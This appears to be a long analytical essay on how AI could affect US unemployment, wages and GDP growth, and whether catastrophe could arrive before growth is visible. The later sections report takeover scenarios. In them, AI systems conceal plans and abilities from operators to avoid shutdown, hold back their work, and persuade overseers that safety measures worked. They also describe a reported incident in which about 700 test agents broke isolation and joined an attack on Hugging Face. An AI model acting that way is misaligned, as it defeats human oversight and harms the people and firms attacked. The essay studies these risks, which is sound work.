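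If each AI system could do the ordinary work of a hundred people across many occupations, the head counts given earlier would fall a hundredfold. In AI research, a few million expert systems could plausibly change the economy more than hundreds of millions of AI office workers, if the feedback is strong enough and people keep control of the results. Intelligence is much less of a substitute for numbers in physical work. A superintelligent engineer might reduce the number of robots an economy needs, or the years it takes to build them, but growth of 30% a year would still require an enormous number of human workers or robots.

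## Would jobs and wages be disrupted before output grows much?

Unemployment could rise well before output does, because an AI worker that replaces someone adds nothing to GDP until that person finds other work. If five million AI workers each took one American's job within a year, unemployment could reach the level of a serious recession. Growth of 30% would take at least 50 million AI workers.

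### From lost jobs to unemployment

When AI displaces people at a steady rate, the extra number out of work at any time is

extra unemployed = people displaced a year × years each takes to find new work

In November 2026, the US labour force was 170.5 million people, of whom about 6.9 million (4.0%) were unemployed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). The table adds the extra unemployed to these 6.9 million.

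| People displaced a year | Unemployment if each takes four months to find work | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 million | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| 5 million | 5.0% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| 10 million | 6.0% | 9.9% | 15.8% |

Karger and colleagues note that unemployment stayed above 7% for years after the 2008 financial crisis. Reaching 7% today would take 5 million more unemployed people. The pandemic caused a bigger and faster shock. Between February and April 2020, labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, fell from 63.3% to 60.1%. At today's population, the same drop would be about 8.6 million people.

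Ordinary turnover is larger than any of these numbers. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that 1.9 million Americans had been unemployed for less than five weeks, which implies that roughly 20 million spells of unemployment begin each year and last about four months on average. If AI displaced another 5 million people a year, the number of new spells would rise by a quarter. If those people found work as quickly as everyone else, the unemployment rate would rise by only one percentage point.

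Workers displaced by AI would probably take longer to find jobs than other unemployed people. Many unemployed people return to the kind of work they did before, but a displaced bookkeeper may have to learn a new occupation while thousands of other bookkeepers do the same. According to Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026), 28% of the unemployed have already been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

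The unemployment rate would also exclude people who gave up looking for work. In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the rate fell slightly because 178,000 people left the labour force.

### Why output would lag behind

Suppose companies add 2.5 million AI workers a year, and each displaces one person, who takes two years to find a new job. For the first two years, the AI workers only replace what the displaced people produced, so output doesn't rise, and unemployment climbs to 7%. After that, people return to work as fast as others lose their jobs, so unemployment stays at 7%, and growth is about one percentage point higher than it would have been.

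One extra percentage point of growth would take 9 to 16 years to detect, by the formula used earlier. People would notice three extra points of unemployment sooner. US unemployment would reach 7% when the country had 5 million AI workers. For the economy to grow by 30% in a year, the US would have to add about 50 million AI workers if other capital grew in step, or 75 million if it didn't, and the people they displaced would have to find new work at once.

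The example assumes that every AI worker takes somebody's job. But when programming gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, so some AI workers displace nobody. If half of them displaced nobody, it would take 10 million AI workers to raise unemployment to 7%, and output would start rising immediately.

Unemployment would depend more on how fast AI displaces workers than on how many it eventually displaces. If AI displaced 50 million Americans and each took a year to find new work, unemployment would be 4.8% if the displacement were spread over 40 years, 7% over ten years, and 19% over two. The actual gap between the fast and slow cases would be larger, because finding a job takes longer when more people are looking.

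Those 50 million AI workers would raise US output by about 20% if everyone they displaced moved to an equally productive job, and not at all if nobody did.

### What has happened so far

AI has probably displaced too few Americans to raise unemployment much. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had got a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three per cent of the labour force is 5 million people, or about 1.5 million a year. If each took four months to find work, they would add only 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate. The survey hasn't been peer reviewed, and people don't always know why they lost a job.

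It also can't count people who were never hired, and the best evidence of disruption concerns them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. That gap was 15% in July 2025, according to Exame's *Mercado de trabalho sente efeito da IA primeiro entre jovens* (2026).

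Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave. The gap is concentrated in occupations where AI mainly automates tasks instead of helping workers do them. Pay hasn't fallen, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Similar patterns have appeared elsewhere. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But fewer employees were leaving too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily was no different from that at other firms. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that South Korea lost 285,000 jobs among people under 30 between June 2022 and June 2026, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI, while employment of people in their fifties rose by 173,000 in the same industries. The article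 also cites a Goldman Sachs finding that US call centres employ 39% fewer people than their past trend predicts, though Goldman doesn't claim that AI is the only cause.

None of this establishes that AI caused the losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that the gap they found shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before generative AI, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. In Denmark, a study cited by Karger and colleagues found similar declines among young workers, but no link to whether their employers had adopted AI. Hiring was also weak for other reasons. US employers added fewer than 10,000 jobs a month in 2025, which Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes to uncertainty over trade policy. When firms stop hiring but don't lay anyone off, people looking for their first job suffer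 most, whether or not AI is the reason.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a jobs crisis. It looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates enter the job market. Their unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when the study included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. It did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

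Both American findings could be right. According to *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (The Indian Express, 2026), employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the 40% of jobs most affected by AI, but grew by 10% in the rest. If young people who would once have become programmers are quickly finding other work, a large shift between occupations doesn't have to raise unemployment. Some may still earn less than they would have, or work in jobs that don't use their degrees.

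### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey of forecasts about AI and the US economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, and only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location.

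The survey described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Assist people, and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and drive taxis anywhere | 47% |
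| Rapid | Surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, and do years of research in months or days | 14% |

Most economists therefore expected large advances in AI, yet their median forecast for growth was only 2.5% a year, both for the years up to 2030 and for the late 2040s. Official and private forecasters typically expect about 2% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The economists also gave forecasts that assumed the rapid scenario had come true.

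| Measure (economists' medians) | Recent value | 2030, rapid | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

These forecasts suggest that AI would disrupt jobs before it visibly raised growth. In the rapid scenario, growth in 2030 is 0.8 percentage points higher than the economists otherwise expect, a difference that would take 14 to 25 years to detect. There are also about 5 million fewer people in the labour force, and participation is below 60% for the first time since the 1970s. Little of this would show up in the unemployment rate, because the economists expect most people who lose their jobs to stop looking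 for work. By 2050, the share of adults with a job would fall from about 60% to 52%.

Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in participation to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs. Spread over 25 years, that loss is slow compared with ordinary turnover, which helps explain why the economists don't foresee a collapse. They also expect faster AI progress to raise the median household's real income, to $100,000 in 2050 instead of $93,000.

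There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. For the rapid scenario in 2050, the economists' typical 80% range runs from 1% to 7% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation. AI experts' medians were 5.3% growth, 8% unemployment and a labour share of 40%. No group's median was close to 30% growth. The survey prominently displayed past data beside each question, which may have kept forecasts close to the historical record.

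### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In that reading, forecasters broadly agree about AI's current effects, how fast firms adopt it, and how well its output replaces human services, but differ mainly over how capable AI will become. Daron Acemoglu's low forecasts and other economists' forecasts of explosive growth would then both make sense, because they assume very different levels of AI capability.

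Karger and colleagues tested this by asking everyone about the same scenarios. Economists' growth forecasts weren't similar even when they all assumed rapid progress, which is evidence against Cunningham's view. About 84% of the total variation in economists' forecasts for 2030 growth came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level AI would reach.

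Their method combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is more likely as disagreement about economics. A rough calculation from the economists' answers suggests that this accounts for only one or two of the 16 points. A larger problem is that the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI that barely qualified while another imagined a superintelligent system. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity but think it had little effect, because the written explanations suggested that people understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

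The two conclusions are also about different groups of people. Published forecasts include the most extreme views about AI, which few of the surveyed economists held. Economists who expect similar AI can disagree widely about its effects, even if Acemoglu and the most enthusiastic AI developers disagree mostly about what AI will be like.

### What happens to wages when AI can do everything

The economists' forecast of a 45% labour share in 2050 is mild compared with the long-run result in *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and fine dining is probably accessory.

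Computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work. People can still do some of it, but they no longer limit output. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to do everything that human workers do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A person whose job would take c units to replicate earns A · c. An employer won't pay more than that, because computers could do the job for the same money. People who do accessory work earn less than the cost of replacing them, which is why nobody bothers to automate it.

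Labour's share of income is then H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Using the earlier estimate of 10^15 operations a second for a human brain, the world's 3.6 billion workers have about 90 times the rated capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If chip capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would match the workers' capacity in about five years, when labour's share would be 50%, and reach 100 times their capacity in ten, when labour's share would be 1%. Restrepo cites higher estimates for the brain, and each tenfold increase would delay both dates by two and a half years. The calculation also assumes AI that can do every job, which doesn't exist.

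Labour's share of income can fall without total wages falling. In this example, output grows about fiftyfold while labour's share drops from 50% to 1%, so total wages stay the same. Restrepo argues that they would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, some workers could leave, set up an economy without AI and produce what they used to, which would raise total output. In his model, markets already arrange work to maximise output, so no such move could raise it, and total wages therefore can't fall below their pre-AI level.

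That protects the total, but individual workers can still lose. How painful the change is depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, computers first take over the tasks that are cheapest to automate, and pay declines gradually as people move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, each advance can put people out of work at once, and wages drop suddenly. People whose work AI can't yet do earn a large premium until it can. Existing chips could run far more AI workers than customers seem to be paying for, which suggests that the second case is closer to the present.

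### Could wages fall below what people need to live?

Restrepo argues that total wages won't fall, but he acknowledges that his argument fails if people and AI compete for something whose supply can't grow, such as land. Workers who wanted to set up an economy without AI would need farms and building sites, and AI companies might outbid them.

Matthew Barnett argued in an article for Epoch AI that wages could eventually fall below subsistence, the level that just covers food and other necessities. His reasoning follows from the output equation used earlier, Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by n while capital and technology stay the same, wages fall by a factor of n^0.3. Ten times as much labour halves wages, and a thousand times as much cuts them by 87%. Barnett accepts that better technology would push wages up, but expects technological progress to run out eventually.

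Reaching that point in a rich country would take an enormous number of AI workers. The US would need more than 5,000 times as much labour as it has now to bring the average worker's cost down from about $130,000 a year to $10,000, assuming no new buildings or equipment. Output would then be about 400 times its present level, and companies would surely invest some of it. In this equation, wages wouldn't fall at all if capital grew as fast as labour.

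The fixed supply of land is the harder problem. Suppose land earns 5% of income and every other input grows a thousandfold. Wages would then fall by about 30%. Few Americans would starve as a result, but the fall could be disastrous in countries where many people already live close to subsistence. If other inputs are a poor substitute for land, wages would fall much further. Someone who needs an acre to grow food would have to outbid a company that could use the same acre to run thousands of AI workers.

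Once AI can do every task, an employer can use it in place of a person, whether economists count it as labour or capital. This weakens the optimistic argument that AI is a tool, and so will raise wages as more capital has throughout the industrial era. Comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they are relatively best at, implies that people would still have something useful to do, but it might not pay enough to live on.

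Low wages also wouldn't have to mean poverty, because people could live on investments, public payments or charity. Barnett himself is optimistic about this. In an economy 400 times as large as today's, a 1% tax would raise four times the present GDP. But workers have often won a share of output because employers needed them. If employers no longer did, workers would depend much more on the goodwill of governments and of whoever owned the computers.

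### Would lost wages shrink the economy?

People who lose their wages also spend less. If shops and restaurants then lay off staff, unemployment could spread far beyond the jobs that AI took. In the extreme version of this argument, automation destroys its own market, because nobody can afford what AI produces.

The standard reply is that whatever employers save on wages goes to their owners, customers or AI suppliers, who can spend or invest it. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, but output keeps growing. The economy would produce more of what those owners wanted, including data centres, and less of what wage earners used to buy.

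This is a good answer to the claim that output must stay low for ever, but it is less convincing about the first few years. Five million displaced American workers would account for about $650 billion a year in labour costs, or 2% of GDP. Suppose they would have spent 90% of that money, while the people who gain it spend only 40%. Unless the rest pays for new investment, total spending falls by about 1% of GDP, enough to turn weak growth into a mild recession. Investment in AI would fill less of the gap than its size suggests, because much of the equipment is imported.

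Central banks can respond by cutting interest rates, which encourages people and firms to borrow and spend. The Federal Reserve has room to do so. Infokava reports that in early December 2026, with inflation at 3.8%, investors expected it to raise its rate to between 4% and 4.25%. But rate cuts take many months to work, and they don't retrain workers. If people lost jobs faster than they could retrain, a central bank might keep total spending up while millions stayed out of work.

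## Could a catastrophe come before growth is visible?

A catastrophe could come before growth is visible, because it may take far fewer AI systems to do enormous harm than to move GDP. Raising world growth by one percentage point takes tens of millions of AI workers, whereas a few hundred AI agents have already broken into a company's computers. Researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely to come first.

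Paul Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so growth would give several years' warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, expects growth to stay ordinary until the world suddenly ends. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates, but could come years after.

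The order matters because rapid growth would be hard to ignore. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that a gradual change would give people time to test AI systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and to involve governments. If the change were sudden, they would have to prepare every precaution without that experience.

### How much warning growth would give

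The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that even gradual progress in AI could show up in GDP very late. If AI's output grows much faster than the rest of the economy, it remains a small share of total output until shortly before it becomes the majority.

A long reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, works through an example in which AI output triples every year and simply adds to what people produce. If AI output is a fraction a of human output and grows k-fold each year, total output grows over the next year by

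a(k − 1) / (1 + a)

Suppose AI output grows by a factor of k each year, and a is the ratio of AI output to human output. Total output first doubles within a year when a reaches 1/(k − 2). If AI output triples every year, this happens once AI produces as much as people do, and total output grows by 7%, 20% and 50% in the three years before that. The table applies the same formula to other growth rates of AI output, leaving out ordinary growth in human output.

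| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the doubling year starts | Growth three years before | Two years before | One year before | Rise in output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | twice human output | 17% | 36% | 67% | 2.9 times |
| 3× | equal to human output | 7% | 20% | 50% | 2.0 times |
| 5× | a third | 1% | 5% | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 10× | an eighth | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 1.1 times |

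Ordinary growth of 3% a year adds about 13% over four years, which pushes the second row just past a doubling but makes little difference to the last two rows. Christiano's prediction therefore holds if AI output grows by no more than about threefold a year. If it grows tenfold a year, governments would have one year of obviously unusual growth, and they would get the figures for much of that year only after it ended.

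The rates in the table match the earlier projections of how many AI workers the world's chips could run. In those projections, the number grew 2.5-fold a year with extra chips alone and up to tenfold when efficiency also improved. On this simple model, how much warning there is depends largely on how fast efficiency improves. If the number of AI workers triples each year, it rises from about 130 million worldwide to 400 million during the year of 7% growth. If it grows tenfold each year, it rises from 45 million to 450 million in the last year before the doubling begins.

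Christiano expects the real economy to give more warning than this, mainly because AI and human labour complement each other, so together they produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. In the CES equation used for remote work, if the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is 4 and AI output triples each year, growth is 7%, 15%, 32% and 61% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, which adds a year of clear warning. If AI output grows tenfold each year, growth is only 3% and 19% in the last two years before the doubling. If the elasticity is below 1, output may not double in a year until AI can do nearly everything.

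He also expects a shortage of computers for experiments to slow AI progress, and investment to grow more slowly. But growth could be more sudden if only a few people work on AI research while most AI systems do. AI progress could then speed up when AI's total output equals the work of millions of people, long before it equals that of billions. That would depend on the research feedback discussed earlier.

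Christiano originally put the chance of a fast takeoff, one that breaks his four-year rule, at 30%, then raised it to 40–50% in the reply. Nearly all of that probability covers cases close to the boundary, and he put the chance of a really abrupt jump below 10%. He has moved closer to Yudkowsky on the formal definition but further from him on how sudden the change would be.

Another commenter thinks complementarity is so low that it hardly matters, and cites Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits how much you can speed up the whole. Presumably the commenter expects companies to remove people altogether once people become the slowest part. So far, the evidence from programming favours Christiano's view, since human review still limits how much AI-written code reaches users. That limit may disappear if reviewers approve whatever AI writes.

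Christiano thinks the biggest question is how much revenue general-purpose AI will earn before it transforms the economy. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thinks growth will very likely be a warning. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, he thinks whether growth is a warning depends on how one values speculative investments in AI. The main providers were earning about $90 billion a year in early 2026, which doesn't yet settle the question. If their revenue tripled every year, it would pass $10 trillion in a little over four years.

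Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, describe what an early warning might look like. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, which nobody could miss. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, an effect that would take decades to detect.

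History gives Christiano some support. Kokotajlo checked estimates of world output for the research group AI Impacts, looking for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, when the data are very sparse. But one of them coincides with the beginning of agriculture, which is the sort of change that people compare AI with.

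### Why growth might stay ordinary until the end

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over these predictions in a published conversation. Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He gave three main reasons why progress in AI might not show up in economic output before a catastrophe.

One reason a catastrophe could come first is that governments and other institutions adopt new technology slowly. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that approval takes up most of the time, so designing one in an hour would save almost nothing. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. AI could cause a catastrophe without the official permission that a car needs to go on the road.

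AI systems might also hide what they can do. An AI that could conceal 95% of its plans from its operators would have good reason to delay acting on them, since the operators might discover the other 5% and shut it down. That reason would disappear once it could conceal them all, so a small improvement in ability could produce a large change in behaviour. If the AI also held back its best work while it waited, output would be lower than its abilities allowed.

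Finally, Yudkowsky thinks some abilities matter only once they are complete. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced hardly any power. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, but they don't build nuclear plants at all.

Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies are deliberately trying to make AI useful, so if a small change would make a product ten times better, somebody will probably find it early. Alexander adds a calculation that he considers forced. Humans and chimpanzees split about 7 million years ago, which is just over 1% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is roughly one year, which would be too short for output to double before the next stage arrived.

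Events since 2021 have supported parts of each view. AI has become useful gradually, as Christiano expected, and it has taken on more of Anthropic's research over months. Regulation hasn't kept AI out of programming, call centres or law firms. But US output is still growing at close to its usual rate, even though AI can now do work that seemed far off in 2021, so AI's abilities can improve a lot without visibly changing GDP growth. Ordinary growth today can't settle the dispute, because both men would have expected it while AI revenue was below 1% of GDP.

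The argument that AI systems may be hiding their abilities is the hardest to test. Hidden abilities are unlikely to explain much of today's low output, because many systems from competing companies would have to hide them, and a system that deliberately did poor work would lose customers to one that didn't. Competition offers less protection if a system is used only inside the company that made it.

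### Taking power and growing an economy

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo observes that growth and a point of no return would each need certain AI abilities, followed by some delay while those abilities took effect. Unless the abilities and the delays are similar, there's no reason to expect the two events to happen at the same time. This argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability.

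He then suggests why a point of no return might need less. New AI abilities usually appear first in expensive systems, like the million-dollar-a-day AI described earlier, which a political faction might pay for long before employers would. In another of his scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $20 million, about 150 times the cost of an average American worker, so no employer would use it for bookkeeping. A large technology company could afford a hundred copies, at $2 billion a year, but they would have no measurable effect on economic output.

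Taking power might also be quicker than transforming an economy, which requires designing products, building factories and displacing companies that have already paid for their own factories. Cortés, by comparison, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the people in charge that its safety measures had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Kokotajlo adds that dozens of groups can already cause a catastrophe, but none can accelerate world growth.

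His other scenarios could happen without a power-seeking AI. Rival governments might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, so it wouldn't raise output. AI-generated persuasion might make it much harder for people to agree on what to do about AI. Or a company that dismissed the risks might use its own AI to win the public argument.

These scenarios show that a catastrophe could come first, but not that it probably would. Kokotajlo says uncertainty supports his view. Suppose growth most likely becomes visible two years before the point of no return, but the gap between them has a standard deviation of four years. If the gap follows a bell curve, there is still a 31% chance that the point of no return comes first. Wide uncertainty therefore makes that order hard to rule out, but it is the more likely order only if Kokotajlo is also right that taking power is easier than transforming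 an economy.

He offers European conquest as a precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was apparently still following its old trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He argues that for much of the world, the point of no return had passed before the industrial revolution began.

A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous 500 years. The world output figures Kokotajlo gave in reply imply a similar increase in growth, from 0.10% a year between 1000 and 1500 to about 0.27% between 1500 and 1700.

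Nobody at the time could have detected a change that small. But if today's 3% growth rose by the same proportion, it would reach about 8%, and everyone would know within a year or so. So the precedent shows that conquest can come before growth takes off, but not that it would come before modern statisticians could see the growth. Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced country would be a better measure than world output.

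He describes his view as a strong opinion, lightly held. In a later review of the article, he stood by it and said that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios where the point of no return comes before growth. He also reported that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano expects AI to shorten product development enough that companies could use a new system, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one arrived.

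So far, companies have been slower than that. Most still use AI lightly, while AI developers release much better models within a year. If these delays persist, Kokotajlo is more likely to be right. But the delays could shrink quickly once AI can do whole jobs and companies no longer have to reorganise their staff around it.

### How many AI systems would a catastrophe take?

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to overpower humanity, because it could win by numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of how much each takes, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times as many as serve in the US armed forces, including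 reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money, pay for more computers and make themselves cheaper to run, so there might soon be billions of them. Karnofsky compares this to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He argues that having many competing companies wouldn't help if their AI systems cooperated against people.

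To estimate whether the AI systems could win, Karnofsky assumes that they want to do this and can coordinate. The number of copies is plausible and similar to a projection by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the computers used to train a very powerful AI could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies working around the clock at those speeds would count as 30 million to 300 million AI workers, a range that includes the 150 million or so in the AI 2027 scenario.

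But as many copies as Karnofsky describes would visibly change the economy if they did ordinary work. Three hundred million of them working around the clock at human speed would count as 900 million AI workers. Spread across the world's jobs, they would raise output by about 17%. Karnofsky expects companies to create huge numbers of AI systems and use them throughout the economy because it is profitable. In that case, growth would probably be visible before the catastrophe. It would stay hidden only if the copies did other work, such as research inside the company that trained them.

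Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both think a catastrophe might take far fewer copies, because one system that could design a decisive weapon or manipulate a few powerful people wouldn't need many. Their claim is harder to check than Karnofsky's because it depends on abilities nobody has observed. Copies would still be useful for doing many things at once, and any plan that involved building something would face the same physical delays as economic growth.

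The number of AI copies can also exaggerate how many independent decision-makers there are. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each with one to three leading AI systems and a million copies of each system running. He says this amounts to about ten minds deciding almost everything. Soldiers can refuse orders, and some usually do. That safeguard may be missing if a million copies share the same faulty goal.

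The closest thing to a real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its AI agents. About 700 of them communicated with one another, though they were supposed to be isolated, and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If these agents had each done one average person's job instead, they would have raised US output by about 0.0003%. The attack had no visible effect on GDP either, so a group of AI systems can do noticeable harm while being far too small to affect economic statistics.

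That doesn't mean 700 agents could cause a catastrophe. METR's investigation suggested that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, and OpenAI moved to contain them. One break-in doesn't show what agents could achieve against governments and companies that were all fighting back. Human hackers also cause harm every year that doesn't show up in GDP. The incident is better evidence about coordination, which Karnofsky had to assume. Hundreds of agents coordinated without permission, though only for a short time.

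### Why weak links could bring harm forward

Charles Jones argues that weak links, the tasks that limit output, delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. AI has to take over nearly all of these tasks to transform the economy, but breaking just one may be enough to do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would add little to growth, but somebody could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

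The CES equation shows how lopsided this can be. Software is about 2% of the US economy.

| Change in software | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | up 0.9% | up 2% |
| 90% lost | down 51% | down 15% |

The loss figures are for damage that lasts all year and that nobody finds a way around. If engineers restored everything within a week, even the larger loss would be only about 1% of a year's output. Still, the weak links that would slow growth would also make sabotage more damaging, so anyone who expects little growth from AI because of them has more reason to worry about early harm.

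Defenders would have AI too. A superhuman programmer could find and repair flaws as well as exploit them, and banks can keep backups. Either side could have the advantage, depending on who gets the best systems first and how quickly organisations install repairs. People could also recover from a financial collapse, so it would be a disaster but not a point of no return.

In his February 2026 slides, Jones distinguishes the danger of people misusing AI from that of losing control of AI more powerful than us, which he compares to aliens arriving on Earth. The weak-links argument applies mostly to misuse. It makes loss of control more likely only if an AI could gain power by threatening to break something essential.

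### Weighing growth against extinction

Jones also asks how much people should pay to avoid such a disaster. He values preventing one death at $10 million, around the figure US government agencies typically use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removes the risk. Jones suggests that a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, would be easy to justify.

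By the same arithmetic, a 1% chance of extinction would cancel out about 14 years of visibly faster growth. US output is about $90,000 per person. If AI added one percentage point to growth every year, the extra income per person would take about 14 years to add up to $100,000, the amount that would offset a 1% risk.

The comparison gets harder when the gains are very large, because each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. Jones examines this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), and a much simpler model shows why it matters. Suppose AI will either make everyone ten times richer for good or, with probability δ, kill everyone. If people have 40 years left to live, the $10 million figure makes each year worth about 2.8 years' income. They should accept the gamble only if

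δ < G / (2.8 + G)

where G is the value of the extra income to them on the same scale. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, G is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) and the limit is 45%. If extra income loses its value faster, in proportion to the square of income, G is 0.9 and the limit is 24%. Even infinite income would raise that limit only to 26%.

These limits are far too high to use as advice, because the model counts only people alive today and assumes that the only alternative to AI now is no AI ever. A society could instead wait, make the technology safer, and give up only some years of extra income. The model also assumes that the reward comes at the same time as the risk. If the point of no return comes before growth, people take the risk while they are no richer than they are now, and they must pay for any safety work from an economy that AI hasn't yet enlarged.

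In 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, in which Wynne and Derr charted US output per person since 1870 and several possible paths to 2050. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, one path rises steeply towards unlimited wealth, another falls to zero because humanity is extinct, and the realistic middle path adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Thornhill's *Who's right about AI* reports that the Dallas Fed article's central forecast was for output per person to grow 2.1% a year for ten years.

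The detection formula used earlier implies that an extra 0.3 points a year would take at least a century to stand out, so someone following GDP could spend all ten years on the middle path without knowing that AI had done anything. The extreme paths would be obvious once they left the trend, but if the path led to extinction, nobody would be left to act on the information. The chart illustrates well how far apart the possibilities are, but it can't show which is more likely, because they all follow the same 150 years of steady growth.

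### What to watch besides GDP

If GDP may react too late, people need other ways to tell whether growth or catastrophe is more likely to come first. Kokotajlo suggests looking at conditions before the first possible point of no return. These include whether smaller failures have given warning, how varied the leading AI systems are, how worried people have become, and how many separate projects are close to the lead. The table lists signs, based on his argument and Christiano's, that people could look for in advance.

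| What to watch | Growth is more likely to come first if | Catastrophe is more likely to come first if |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | it rises two- or threefold a year into the trillions | abilities leap while it stays in the billions |
| Cost of the first expert-level systems | they cost less than a salary | they cost thousands of dollars an hour |
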